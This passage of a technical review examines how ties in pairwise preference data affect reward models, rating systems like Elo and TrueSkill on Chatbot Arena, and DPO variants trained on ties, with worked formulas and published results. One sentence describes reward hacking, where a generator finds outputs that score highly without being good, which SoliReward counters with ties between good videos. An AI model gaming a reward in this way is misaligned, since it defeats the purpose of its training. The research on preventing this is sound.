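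The algebra explains the figure of 0.50 above. When c = 2, S is a perfect square, and the probability that A wins becomes σ(d/2)². Edwards reads this as two hidden Bradley-Terry comparisons, each with half the reward difference. A wins if it wins both, and a split is a tie. Adding half of the ties to A's wins then gives

σ(d/2)² + σ(d/2) · σ(−d/2) = σ(d/2)

Coin flips therefore halve every difference. This is a mild error, because the order of the responses and the relative distances between them stay the same, and a developer could undo it by halving β. But the halving is exact only if equal responses tie half the time. Szczecinski and Djebbi found that about a quarter of English Premier League football matches over ten seasons were draws, which corresponds to c of about 0.7. Forecasts made with c = 2 were particularly poor.

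Under Rao-Kupper, breaking ties by coin flip or dropping them distorts score differences unevenly. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, coin flips turn the differences of 1, 1 and 2 into 0.77, 0.77 and 1.61. Dropping ties turns them into 1.47, 1.47 and 2.80. In both cases the difference between A and C no longer equals the sum of the other two, so no three scores can reproduce all the differences exactly.

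Dropping ties under Davidson's model makes the estimate of d less precise, and the loss can be larger or smaller than the share of discarded labels suggests. Suppose c = 2 is already known from other pairs. At d = 1, dropping ties discards 47% of the comparisons but only 11% of the statistical information about d. At d = 3, it discards 30% of the comparisons and 57% of the information, because B hardly ever wins and the share of ties is the best available evidence of how far apart the two responses are.

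### Does a draw mean that the players are close?

Under Davidson's model, ties carry no information about d if c is unknown and only one pair is available. The statistician H. A. David objected to this property, and Edwards illustrates it with the 72 comparisons from earlier. If a draw counts as half a win, 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws give a score of 48 to 24, the same as 48 wins and 24 losses without draws. Davidson's model nevertheless estimates a difference of log(32/8) = 1.39 for the record with draws and log(48/24) = 0.69 for the record without them. The Rao-Kupper model's estimate for the record with draws is 0.93, which lies between these two values.

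Edwards agrees with David. If one player has beaten another 15 times and lost 4 times, but with long runs of draws between those games, the two seem closer in strength than they would without the draws. He therefore recommends counting draws as half-wins to estimate the players' strengths, then holding those strengths fixed while estimating the draw parameter. On this view, breaking draws by coin flip gives the right difference in strength by definition, and Davidson's model exaggerates it.

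The 72 comparisons cannot settle the argument. The three outcome frequencies add up to 1, so only two can vary freely, and each tie model has two parameters for a single pair, so every model fits perfectly. The disagreement is partly about whether d should mean the odds among decided comparisons or the expected score over all comparisons, including ties. Words like "shrink" and "inflate" make sense only after choosing one of these meanings.

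Davidson's definition suits a reward model if d is meant to predict which response wins when raters have a preference. The half-win definition fits better if the language model should give a response only slightly more probability than another it usually ties with.

### The bias from forced choices

Most preference datasets contain no ties to drop, because the labelling task forced a choice. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analyse this case. They assume that raters follow the Rao-Kupper model and that a rater who would have called a tie picks each response with equal probability. The coin flip then happens in the rater's head. The dataset shows A as the chosen response with probability P(A preferred) + ½P(tie). Putting the Rao-Kupper formulas over a common denominator gives the odds

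e^d · (1 + θ² + 2θe^d) / (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^d)

A Bradley-Terry model fits these odds with e^(d̂), where d̂ is the learned difference. Taking logarithms and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−d) yields their theorem:

d̂ = d + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) ]

With d = 1 and θ = 3, the fraction is 9.68/12.21 and its logarithm is −0.23, which again leaves a learned difference of 0.77. The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so forced choices pull differences towards zero without reversing their order. As d grows, the fraction approaches 2θ/(1 + θ²), and the error can never exceed

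|d̂ − d| ≤ log( (1 + θ²) / 2θ )

Under the Rao-Kupper model, the bound on the error is 0.22 for θ = 2, 0.51 for θ = 3, 0.96 for θ = 5 and 1.62 for θ = 10. Under Davidson's model, the same coin flips remove about half of any large difference, so the error grows without limit.

How much this matters for real datasets depends mainly on two things. The first is whether raters who see a tie choose at random when forced to pick. In a threshold model, these raters still have some impression of which response is better, but it is too faint to report. If their forced choices follow that impression, they pick A exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, 73% of the time at d = 1, and there is no bias. The theorem covers the opposite extreme, in which impressions below the threshold have no influence. Raters who lean weakly towards the better response would produce a bias between these extremes.

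The second is the size of θ. Liu and colleagues had two language models judge whether the responses in each pair of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model marked 847 as ties and the other 3,553, or roughly 0.5% and 2%. Most of their experiments use θ = 5, which makes even a pair with a reward difference of 3 tie 19% of the time. If people called ties as rarely as these LLM judges, θ would have to be close to 1 and the bias would be negligible. At θ = 1.2, for example, equal responses tie 9% of the time and the bound is below 0.02. Human raters may well call ties more often, and the more often they do, the more the theorem matters.

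Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true reward and gave tied pairs random labels. A model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss on the ties estimated reward differences more accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the random labels. Its average error was 0.02 smaller at θ = 2 and 0.04 smaller at θ = 10. These gains are in the direction the theorem predicts but far below the bounds.

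In principle a developer can correct the bias without collecting any ties. If θ is known and forced raters choose at random, the right loss is the negative logarithm of the forced-choice probability itself:

loss = −log ½[ σ(d − α) + σ(d + α) ]

For the pair in the example, this loss is lowest, on average, at d = 1. The correction that Liu and colleagues describe instead treats the model's current difference as d̂, solves the theorem's equation for d, and puts the solution into the Bradley-Terry loss. That loss is lowest when the solution equals 0.77, which happens when the model's difference is only 0.58. As described, the procedure applies the shrinkage a second time rather than removing it. If training with it helps, the reason would have to be something other than a more accurate d.

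### Telling the tie models apart

The damage from each shortcut depends on the true model, so it would help to know which model raters follow. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models are hard to distinguish on close pairs. Suppose equal responses tie half the time. If A wins 4.35 decided comparisons for every one that B wins, Rao-Kupper predicts ties in 42% of all comparisons and Davidson in 44%. If A wins 156 for every one that B wins, the predictions are 5% and 14%. A useful test therefore needs many comparisons between responses of very different quality, and raters are seldom asked to make the same such comparison more than once.

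The classic dataset on ties was too small for this. Glenn and David, Rao and Kupper, and Davidson all illustrated their models with an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time. They reported no preference in 43 of 300 comparisons. The original labels were on a seven-point scale, and Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted models that use all seven points. With only three outcomes, his first two models reduce to Glenn-David and Rao-Kupper, and *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) identifies the three-outcome version of the last one as Davidson's. Their lack-of-fit statistics were 54.8, 49.8 and 48.2 respectively, where a correct model should average about 53. All three fit well. (The same secretaries judged every pair, so the comparisons may not be independent and the test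 is only approximate.)

A model can also handle ties in a separate step. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask an LLM judge how two texts differ and record which features it mentions. Their model first gives the probability that the judge mentions a feature at all. This probability rises with the size of the difference, so the lack of a mention is evidence that the difference is small. If the judge does mention the feature, the Bradley-Terry formula (with an allowance for a preference for the first or second text) gives the probability that each text is the stronger one. Dropping the cases without a mention would still leave d unbiased, as under Davidson, because whether the judge mentions the feature doesn't alter the odds between the two texts. The same is true of any formula for the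 tie rate that keeps the existence of a preference separate from its direction.

All the classical models also use one tie parameter for every pair. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that this is not enough for comparisons between chatbots. Fitting a separate parameter for each pair would risk overfitting, so the paper calculates each pair's parameter by adding contributions from the two chatbots.

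Raters may have different thresholds too. In *EmoPrefer* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators chose which of two descriptions better captured a person's emotions in a video. Average agreement was 69% when ties were left out and 59% when they were included. We would expect some of that drop with three possible labels instead of two, but different thresholds would also lower agreement. If thresholds vary between raters or kinds of response, a single correction for θ will leave some reward differences too small and others too large.

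## Does a tie mean that two responses are equally good?

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both make ties most likely when two scores are equal, so training on a tie pulls the scores together. Rating systems for games also move two players' ratings closer after a draw, and public arenas have adopted these systems for language models. In Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, two anonymous models respond, and the user's vote changes both models' ratings. Researchers can use the archived votes to check whether draws really occur between models of similar strength.

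### How a draw changes the ratings

The Elo system predicts player A's score in a game from the two players' ratings:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After the game, A's new rating is

R_A + K · (y − E_A)

where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, and K sets the step size. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

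Suppose that A has 1,200 points, B has 1,000, and K is 32. Then A's expected score, E_A, is 0.76, so a draw changes A's rating by 32 × (0.5 − 0.76) = −8.3 points. A drops to 1,191.7, B rises to 1,008.3, and the gap shrinks from 200 points to 183. A win would have raised A's rating by 7.7 points, which is slightly less than the draw lowers it.

Chatbot Arena's online version of the Bradley-Terry model treats a draw as both a win and a loss. The two updates add up to K · (1 − 2E_A), which is twice the Elo update for a draw with the same step size.

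TrueSkill, a system designed for matching players on Xbox Live, represents each player's skill by a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation σ. A player's performance also varies from game to game, with standard deviation β. If the two performances differ by less than a draw margin ε, the game is a draw. This is Glenn and David's threshold applied to games, and it gives

P(A wins) = Φ( (r_A − r_B − ε) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

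After a draw, TrueSkill uses Bayes' rule to update both players' skill distributions. The means move closer together, and the mean of the player with the more uncertain rating moves further.

### What happens if a rating system ignores draws?

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested these updates on three datasets from Chatbot Arena. LMArena has 106,000 votes on 55 text models, SearchArena has 24,000 on 13 models that search for information, and VisionArena has 30,000 on 17 models that accept images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each dataset are draws.

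The researchers went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They compared Elo, Arena's Bradley-Terry version, TrueSkill and Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that tracks the uncertainty of each rating. TrueSkill can predict draws by itself. For the other three, the researchers predicted a draw whenever the two expected win probabilities were close enough, and tuned that margin on the first 5% of votes. They then reran every system without updating the ratings after draws, but still included draws in the test and kept the margin tuned for the original version.

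Ignoring draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and system. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains were small. On SearchArena, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%, while TrueSkill's stayed at 46.9%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

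To look for the cause of draws, the second part of the study had GPT-4.1 score the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 LMArena prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more common for prompts that scored 0 for difficulty and 35% more common for those that scored 0 for subjectivity. With a base rate of 35%, a 37% increase would mean draws in about 48% of votes. Draws were less common for the most subjective prompts, and the other scores made no significant difference. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered, as draws were only 4–11% less common even in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws depend more on the query than on whether the models are equally able.

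### Equal models and equal responses

The weak effect of the rating gap on ties is less of a problem for the classical tie models than it seems. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a larger set of Arena votes. Among pairs at least 20 Elo points apart, the stronger model won 66.7% of the votes that named a winner, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.7. If equal models tie 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts ties in 34% of votes at a difference of 0.7 and 32% at a difference of 1. The Rao-Kupper model predicts 31% and 28%. A nearly flat relationship is roughly what Davidson's model predicts, even though closeness does affect ties in that model.

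Davidson's model could also explain why ignoring draws helps, because it implies that counting them as half-wins shrinks score differences and dropping them does not. Szczecinski and Djebbi showed that the half-win rule fits best when equal players draw half the time. Draws are less common than that in all three datasets.

For Elo, part of the gain may have come from the step size, K. Counting draws as half-wins shrinks the gaps between ratings, but a win or loss still moves a rating by about the same amount, so a lucky result can more easily put two models in the wrong order. A smaller K might recover some of the gain without ignoring any draws. Tang and colleagues suggest a related reason, that Elo improved more because it does not model uncertainty.

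The study's most important limitation for reward learning is that it is about models, whereas a reward model scores responses. If two models both correctly name the capital of France, the tie is poor evidence that the models are equally capable, but the two responses are still equally good and a reward model should give them similar scores. The finding about easy prompts therefore supports interpreting a tie to mean that the responses are equally good, at least for those prompts.

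Similarly, Glickman (2025) points out in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that strong chess players draw more often than weak ones, which can make ratings unreliable if the system ignores it. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) suggests that stronger players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's strategies. In both papers' models, the probability of a draw depends on how strong the players are, as well as on the difference in their strength.

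### What a tie label can record

The meaning of a tie also depends on the options raters have. Chatbot Arena has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. In the 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 that Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Together they make up 36%, so the draws in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* probably include both labels. If so, combining them could have hidden an effect of prompt difficulty, because easy prompts may produce more ties and hard ones more "both are bad" votes.

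Prompts for LLM judges often group different reasons for a tie under one option. The prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) has one option for responses that are "equally good or bad". The prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) has one option for both responses of equal quality and cases where the judge cannot decide.

Tie rates vary between settings, from the 0.5–2% that LLM judges found in Anthropic's preference data to 36% on Chatbot Arena when both of its tie labels are counted. These rates depend on the instructions and the judge as well as the responses, so a threshold estimated in one setting may not work in another.

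| Reason for the tie | What it implies about the scores |
|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | d is close to 0 |
| Both responses are bad | Both scores are low, but d may be large |
| The difference is too small to notice | d is probably small, but need not be 0 |
| The rater cannot judge | Nothing |
| Each response is better in a different way | d depends on how the rater weighs the qualities |
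| An LLM judge reverses when the order is swapped | d is small compared with the judge's noise or position bias |

A loss that is lowest at d = 0 suits the first row. It is a reasonable approximation for the third, but can be badly wrong for the second and fourth.

### When both responses are bad

Chen, Zheng and Zhu provide evidence that "both are bad" votes differ from ordinary ties. They studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of votes naming a winner fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties barely changed. The increase also appeared when comparing the same voters over time, and controlling for the prompt's language, content and difficulty hardly affected it.

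Their explanation is that people vote "both are bad" when even the better response falls below their standard, and that this standard rose as AI models improved. In aggregate, the extra "both are bad" votes came from comparisons that would previously have had a winner, which suggests that many of these voters could still see a difference between the responses. Treating their votes as ties would bring scores closer together than they should be.

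A model can use the label to learn how good the responses are in absolute terms. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, train a language model to read a prompt and predict how well each of 130 chatbots would do on it. One version adds an imaginary "bad" chatbot with a fixed score of 0. Writing φ for e raised to a chatbot's score, and λ for a tie parameter of at least 1, the probabilities are

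P(A preferred) = φ_A / (φ_A + λφ_B + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + φ_A + φ_B)

P(B preferred) has the same form as P(A preferred), and the remaining probability goes to an ordinary tie. With λ = 2, two chatbots that both score 0 get "both bad" 33% of the time and an ordinary tie 17% of the time. If both score 2, they get "both bad" 6% of the time and an ordinary tie 30% of the time. A standard Bradley-Terry model uses only the score difference, which is 0 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two pairs.

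Frick and colleagues used this version to send each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. Their best system scored 25 points above the top individual chatbot on Arena. This shows that choosing a chatbot for each prompt helps, but it doesn't show how much modelling "both bad" votes contributed.

### Uncertain raters and inconsistent judges

A tie from a rater who lacks the knowledge to judge carries no information about the responses. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the score difference by an estimated ability for each rater. A rater who marks every pair as a tie, including pairs that others find easy to separate, would get an ability of 0 in this model, so their ties would have no effect on the scores. This approach needs enough labels from each rater to estimate ability, and a single tie cannot show whether the rater understood the question.

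Other raters understand both responses but cannot rank them, perhaps because one is warmer and the other more rigorous. If the responses were exactly equal, any noticeable improvement to one should break the tie, but fixing a typo will not break it if the rater has no way to weigh warmth against rigour.

Arena votes suggest that similarity produces more ties than this kind of conflict does. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found ties in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, 43% of votes between different sizes of a model from the same generation, and 35% of votes between unrelated models. The difference mostly persisted among pairs with similar score gaps. Models with more similar wording also tied more often. If incomparable strengths caused most ties, we would expect more ties between unlike models. But these are averages over pairs of models,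 and the counts include "both are bad" votes, so they cannot show why any particular user called a tie.

An LLM judge can produce a tie without choosing the tie option. Evaluators sometimes ask it to compare two responses in both orders and record a tie if its choice changes. Suppose the judge prefers A with probability σ(d + b) when A comes first and σ(d − b) when A comes second, where d is the strength of its preference for A apart from order and b is its bias towards the first response. At d = 1, two independent judgments disagree 39% of the time if b = 0 and 71% of the time if b = 2. The responses are the same in both cases, so the extra ties come from position bias.

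### Do ties carry information when a model handles them properly?

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* tested systems that mostly treat a draw as half a win, so its results could reflect a poor rule for draws rather than a lack of information in the draws themselves. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* takes this view and models ties in 1.37 million Arena votes, 20.4% of which were ties. That share suggests the data leave out "both are bad" votes. The framework keeps the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas but adds parameters for each chatbot that make its ties more or less likely.

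The table shows results for the Rao-Kupper version. Each error is the typical difference between the predicted and actual number of ties for a pair of chatbots, with more weight on pairs that have more votes.

| Extra numbers per chatbot | Parameters | Tie error, fitted data | Tie error, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one shared tie parameter) | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 10 | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
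| 20 | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

Adding ten numbers per chatbot halves the error on held-out data, but with twenty the model overfits and loses nearly all of that gain. Other measures improve less. The held-out KL divergence between the actual and predicted outcomes is 0.032 with or without the ten extra numbers. Davidson's version does better with just one number per chatbot, which lowers the held-out tie error from 70.0 to 42.7 and the divergence from 0.033 to 0.028. Bakshi and colleagues describe the framework's held-out results as mixed.

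Better predictions of ties do not necessarily lead to different ratings. The lowest rank correlation between any two of the 30 models in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* was 0.96, so any two models put at least 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order. Bakshi and colleagues found a similar result with a smaller correction for related models. The correction reduced the prediction loss on held-out votes from 2024 by about 0.1%, almost all of it from predicting ties, and hardly changed the leaderboard order.

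In Davidson's model, if models with equal scores tie 35% of the time and the tie parameter is known, ties provide only about 4% of the statistical information about a score difference of 0.7, and wins and losses provide the rest. Ties are more informative when the difference is large, so they could matter more for reward models trained on pairs of responses that differ widely in quality than for ranking chatbots. This assumes that the ties reflect the responses and not the rater or the interface.

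## Does training on ties give better models?

Developers commonly leave near-ties out of training, which implies that training on them doesn't give better models. Chen and colleagues report that Meta's developers kept a pair for Llama 3's DPO training only if the chosen response was labeled better or significantly better. The developers of Qwen2, a 2024 model family from Alibaba, had a reward model score several responses to each prompt and kept only the best and the worst, so near-equal pairs rarely reached the training set.

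Some newer guidance is similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three annotators judge each pair and developers discard pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two votes out of three is 67%, so developers keep only unanimous pairs. But some recent reward models for images and video are trained on ties, and since 2024 several groups have tested whether language models benefit from them.

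### What a tie label does in DPO

Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with the classical tie models. The Rao-Kupper version is called DPO-RK and the Davidson version DPO-D. As before, the loss is the negative log probability of the recorded outcome, which for DPO-RK gives

clear pair: −log σ(d − α)

tied pair: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(θ² − 1)

Here d is DPO's implicit reward difference, α is the tie threshold and θ is e^α. As d rises, the first term of the tie loss shrinks and the second grows, and their gradients cancel at d = 0. When d is positive, the loss pushes it toward 0 with a gradient of σ(α + d) − σ(α − d). If equal responses tie half the time, as Chen and colleagues assume, this gradient is 0.85 at d = 3. In DPO-D it is 0.32 at the same point and never exceeds 0.5. Ordinary DPO doesn't push d toward 0 in this way, because every pair has a winner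 and training always raises the winner's reward relative to the loser's.

A reward difference of zero means that the trained model has the same odds between two responses as the reference policy, so the responses aren't necessarily equally likely. If the reference policy produces A ten times as often as B, training on a tie label pushes the trained model toward the same ten-to-one odds.

DPO training normally starts from the reference policy, where every d is zero, so tied pairs have no effect at first and training on them alone would leave the model unchanged. Once the clear pairs have changed the model, the tied pairs undo changes that favour one of two equal responses.

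### Translation, summaries and arithmetic

Chen and colleagues built their ties automatically. For translation, the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ-mt produced 32 English versions of each Chinese or French sentence, and the metric BLEURT scored each version against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Half of the training pairs were therefore ties.

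For summarisation, the researchers used an existing dataset of preferences between summaries. They first trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on all the pairs with DPO. For each prompt, they then relabelled the pair with the smallest reward difference as a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the data.

Ordinary DPO was trained on the same tied pairs, with one response in each marked as the winner. In translation, the winner was the version with the slightly higher BLEURT score. Adding these pairs lowered performance at almost every level of KL divergence from the reference policy. During training, d barely changed on the tied pairs, and it grew much less on the clear pairs than it did without ties.

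DPO-RK and DPO-D did not lose performance when trained on the same data. They performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with a lower KL divergence. Chen and colleagues varied β for every method, so ordinary DPO could not match this advantage by raising β.

They also tested whether the models could tell ties from clear preferences on new Chinese sentences. With θ = 3, the Rao-Kupper formula makes a tie the likeliest outcome when d is between −0.85 and 0.85. Half of the test pairs were ties, so calling every pair a tie would score 50%. These are the results for β = 0.1:

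| Training | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK on clear and tied pairs | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The overall gain from 60.1% to 73.1% combines a large improvement on ties with a 13-point drop on clear pairs. Some of that drop may come from pairs that DPO-RK ranked correctly by a margin of less than 0.85, which count as errors here.

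The improvement on ties is more than a matter of scale. Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs produced root-mean-square reward differences of about 14.5 on clear pairs and 13.2 on ties, so it separated equal translations almost as strongly as unequal ones. For DPO-RK the figures were 5.2 and 1.3. No single cut-off on the reward difference could have distinguished ties from clear pairs as well for ordinary DPO as for DPO-RK.

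The conference version, from NeurIPS 2025, adds experiments in which Chen and colleagues report better task performance than DPO as well as lower KL divergence. In their slides, a translation pair counts as a tie if metrics disagree about which version is better. For GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, a tie is a random pair of answers to a problem that the model solved in all eight attempts. Such a problem has no wrong answer to reject, so a DPO dataset of right and wrong answers would have to leave it out. In the slides, Chen and colleagues attribute the gain in maths to the model preserving correct answers better, which fits the idea that ties limit unwanted changes.

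### How much of the gain comes from ties?

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same Rao-Kupper loss as DPO-RK, with a smaller threshold of α = 0.5. The data come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. Two responses with the same score count as a tie, and 17% of pairs are ties. Every training set had 20,000 pairs but a different share of ties, so each added tie replaced a pair with a clear winner. The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on these sets with TODO and with ordinary DPO, which treated one response in each tie as the winner.

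GPT-4 Turbo then graded the models' answers on MT-Bench, with these average scores:

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but we can learn little about ties from these wins. With Mistral, TODO did best without ties and got worse as their share grew. Without ties, TODO is just DPO with a margin of 0.5 on every pair, so its lead in the first row must come from the margin. Only Llama 3 gained from ties, and it did best with a 20% share.

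Results on six multiple-choice benchmarks support the same conclusion. For Mistral, TODO averaged 71.0 without ties and 71.2 when 20% of the pairs were ties. DPO's average rose from 66.2 without ties to 70.6 with 10% ties, then fell to 65.6 with 30%. Swings this large suggest that differences between training runs could easily hide a 0.2-point effect or make one appear where there is none.

Liu and colleagues ran two experiments with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The first used no ties and applied their correction for the bias that forced choices cause. The accuracy of Pythia-160M on held-out pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. The larger Pythia-2.8B, trained with the correction, won 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO according to one LLM judge and 54% according to another.

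As shown earlier, this correction does not recover the true reward difference, so the gain needs another explanation. The correction may help because it acts like a higher β. When d is small, the correction at θ = 5 multiplies d by 1.8 inside the loss, which has much the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to 0.18. Liu and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in all their runs, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the correction from that of a higher β.

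The second experiment used ties marked by the two LLM judges. These made up at most about 2% of the pairs, too few to affect training on the full dataset, so the researchers trained on smaller sets with a growing share of ties. As that share grew, the model trained with the Rao-Kupper loss won more often against ordinary DPO, most clearly when every pair was a tie.

That last result doesn't establish that a model learns anything useful from ties alone. If training started from the reference policy, as it normally does in DPO, the tie loss had no gradient and the Rao-Kupper model never changed. The comparison was then between the starting model and one trained on arbitrary winners. It shows that ordinary DPO can do harm when one response in each tie is arbitrarily labeled the winner, which agrees with the translation results.

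Outside language, *RENEW* (2026) found almost no effect from training on ties. It uses preferences to train world models, which predict what happens next in an environment such as a maze or a box-pushing puzzle. A program compares two predictions with the truth and declares a tie only if their errors are identical. Counting ties as half a preference each way, instead of excluding them, lowered the final error in some comparisons and raised it in others, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped in all six.

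### Do ties from human raters help?

Most of these experiments relied on a metric or a model to identify ties. The translation experiments used BLEURT both to create the ties and to grade the results. In the main *TODO* experiments, ties were defined by scores from one version of GPT-4, and another version graded the answers. Such tests show that a model can learn which outputs the metric treats as equal, but a reader may judge them differently. Liu and colleagues call the lack of human-labelled ties the main limitation of their work.

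Guo and colleagues ran a smaller test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with ties making up 17% of the training pairs. Adding the ties raised TODO's accuracy on clear test pairs from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. This is the most direct evidence here that human ties can improve a language model's judgment of preferences. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores defined the ties, adding them lowered TODO's accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4%.

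The result depends on the threshold, however:

| Threshold α | Arena accuracy without ties | Arena accuracy with 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| 0.2 | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

The main comparison uses α = 0.1, which shows the largest gain. The UltraFeedback test set has 1,500 pairs, so the standard error of one accuracy figure is about 1.1 points, and most of these differences could be due to chance. MT-Bench scores rose slightly with ties at all four thresholds, but DPO's score also rose, from 5.50 to 5.71.

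A threshold of 0.1 is also too small to describe the voters, since it implies that even equal responses tie only 5% of the time, well below the 17% in the data. At this setting the tie loss is almost the same as entering each tie in ordinary DPO twice, once with each response as the winner. The gain therefore doesn't depend on an accurate model of ties. It may come from the two opposite labels cancelling. Their combined loss is lowest when d is zero, which keeps the model from memorising an arbitrary winner, as it could with a single label, especially over three passes through the data.

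*EditReward* (2025), a reward model for edited images, explicitly splits ties in this way. Annotators rate each image on two dimensions, so when two images tie overall, A may be better on one dimension and B on the other. The method turns such a tie into two training pairs with opposite winners, and the paper reports a smoother training loss and steadier validation gains. In a model with a single score, the two labels together only push d toward zero, so they would not teach the model which image was better on which dimension.

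*SoliReward* (2025), a reward model for generated video, trains on ties between two good videos but not between two bad ones, because two videos can both contain deformed figures without being equally deformed. The same objection applies to Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" votes. VideoAlign, an earlier video reward model, keeps both kinds of tie. SoliReward uses the good ties to prevent reward hacking, in which a generator finds outputs that score highly without being good. Training only on wins and losses keeps pushing scores apart, and adding ties between good videos keeps their scores close.

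### Ties and irrelevant features

Standard benchmarks may also miss one benefit of ties. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, it is hard to tell from pairs with a clear winner alone whether raters reward length or quality. A tie between a long and a short answer of equal quality is evidence that length itself doesn't matter.

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by researchers who wrote an ICML paper on this idea, describes a proof and experiments. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes the weights only slightly. Under these assumptions, DPO gives some weight to irrelevant features that correlate with quality, even with unlimited data. Adding ties with random or two-way labels reduces that weight, as long as the tied responses differ in those features. The loss function stays the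 same.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better, while details such as street number and lobby size were irrelevant. In the training data, the irrelevant details had a 0.99 correlation with quality. The tests kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
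|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus 30% ties with similar irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus 30% ties with contrasting irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties were added to the full set of clear pairs, so these models had more data. But the two kinds of tie added the same amount of data and gave different results, which suggests that their content mattered. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, increasing the number of clear pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy at about 25% when the correlation was reversed. With ties as a quarter of the data, accuracy reached around 70% at 32,000 pairs.

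Accuracy in the first column hardly changes, so a test on data like the training set would have shown no benefit from ties here. That could be one reason the gains in *TODO* look small, although its RewardBench test used pairs from other sources.

One reader of the post objected that the method only changes the dataset to weaken the misleading correlation. The authors replied that it is an especially easy way to do so, because developers don't need to identify the irrelevant features, as they would if they built pairs in which the better response lacked a particular feature. Developers do still need pairs that are truly close in quality. In the hotel experiment a formula guarantees this, but human raters may be swayed by the features that the ties are meant to neutralise. If raters overvalue length, they may call a tie between a good short answer and a weaker long one, and training on that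 tie would preserve their bias.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) starts from a fixed pool of ties and a limited training budget, and selects the ties estimated to reduce reliance on irrelevant features the most. The hotel results suggest that some ties are more informative than others, which makes selecting among them more useful.

### Equal scores for equally correct answers

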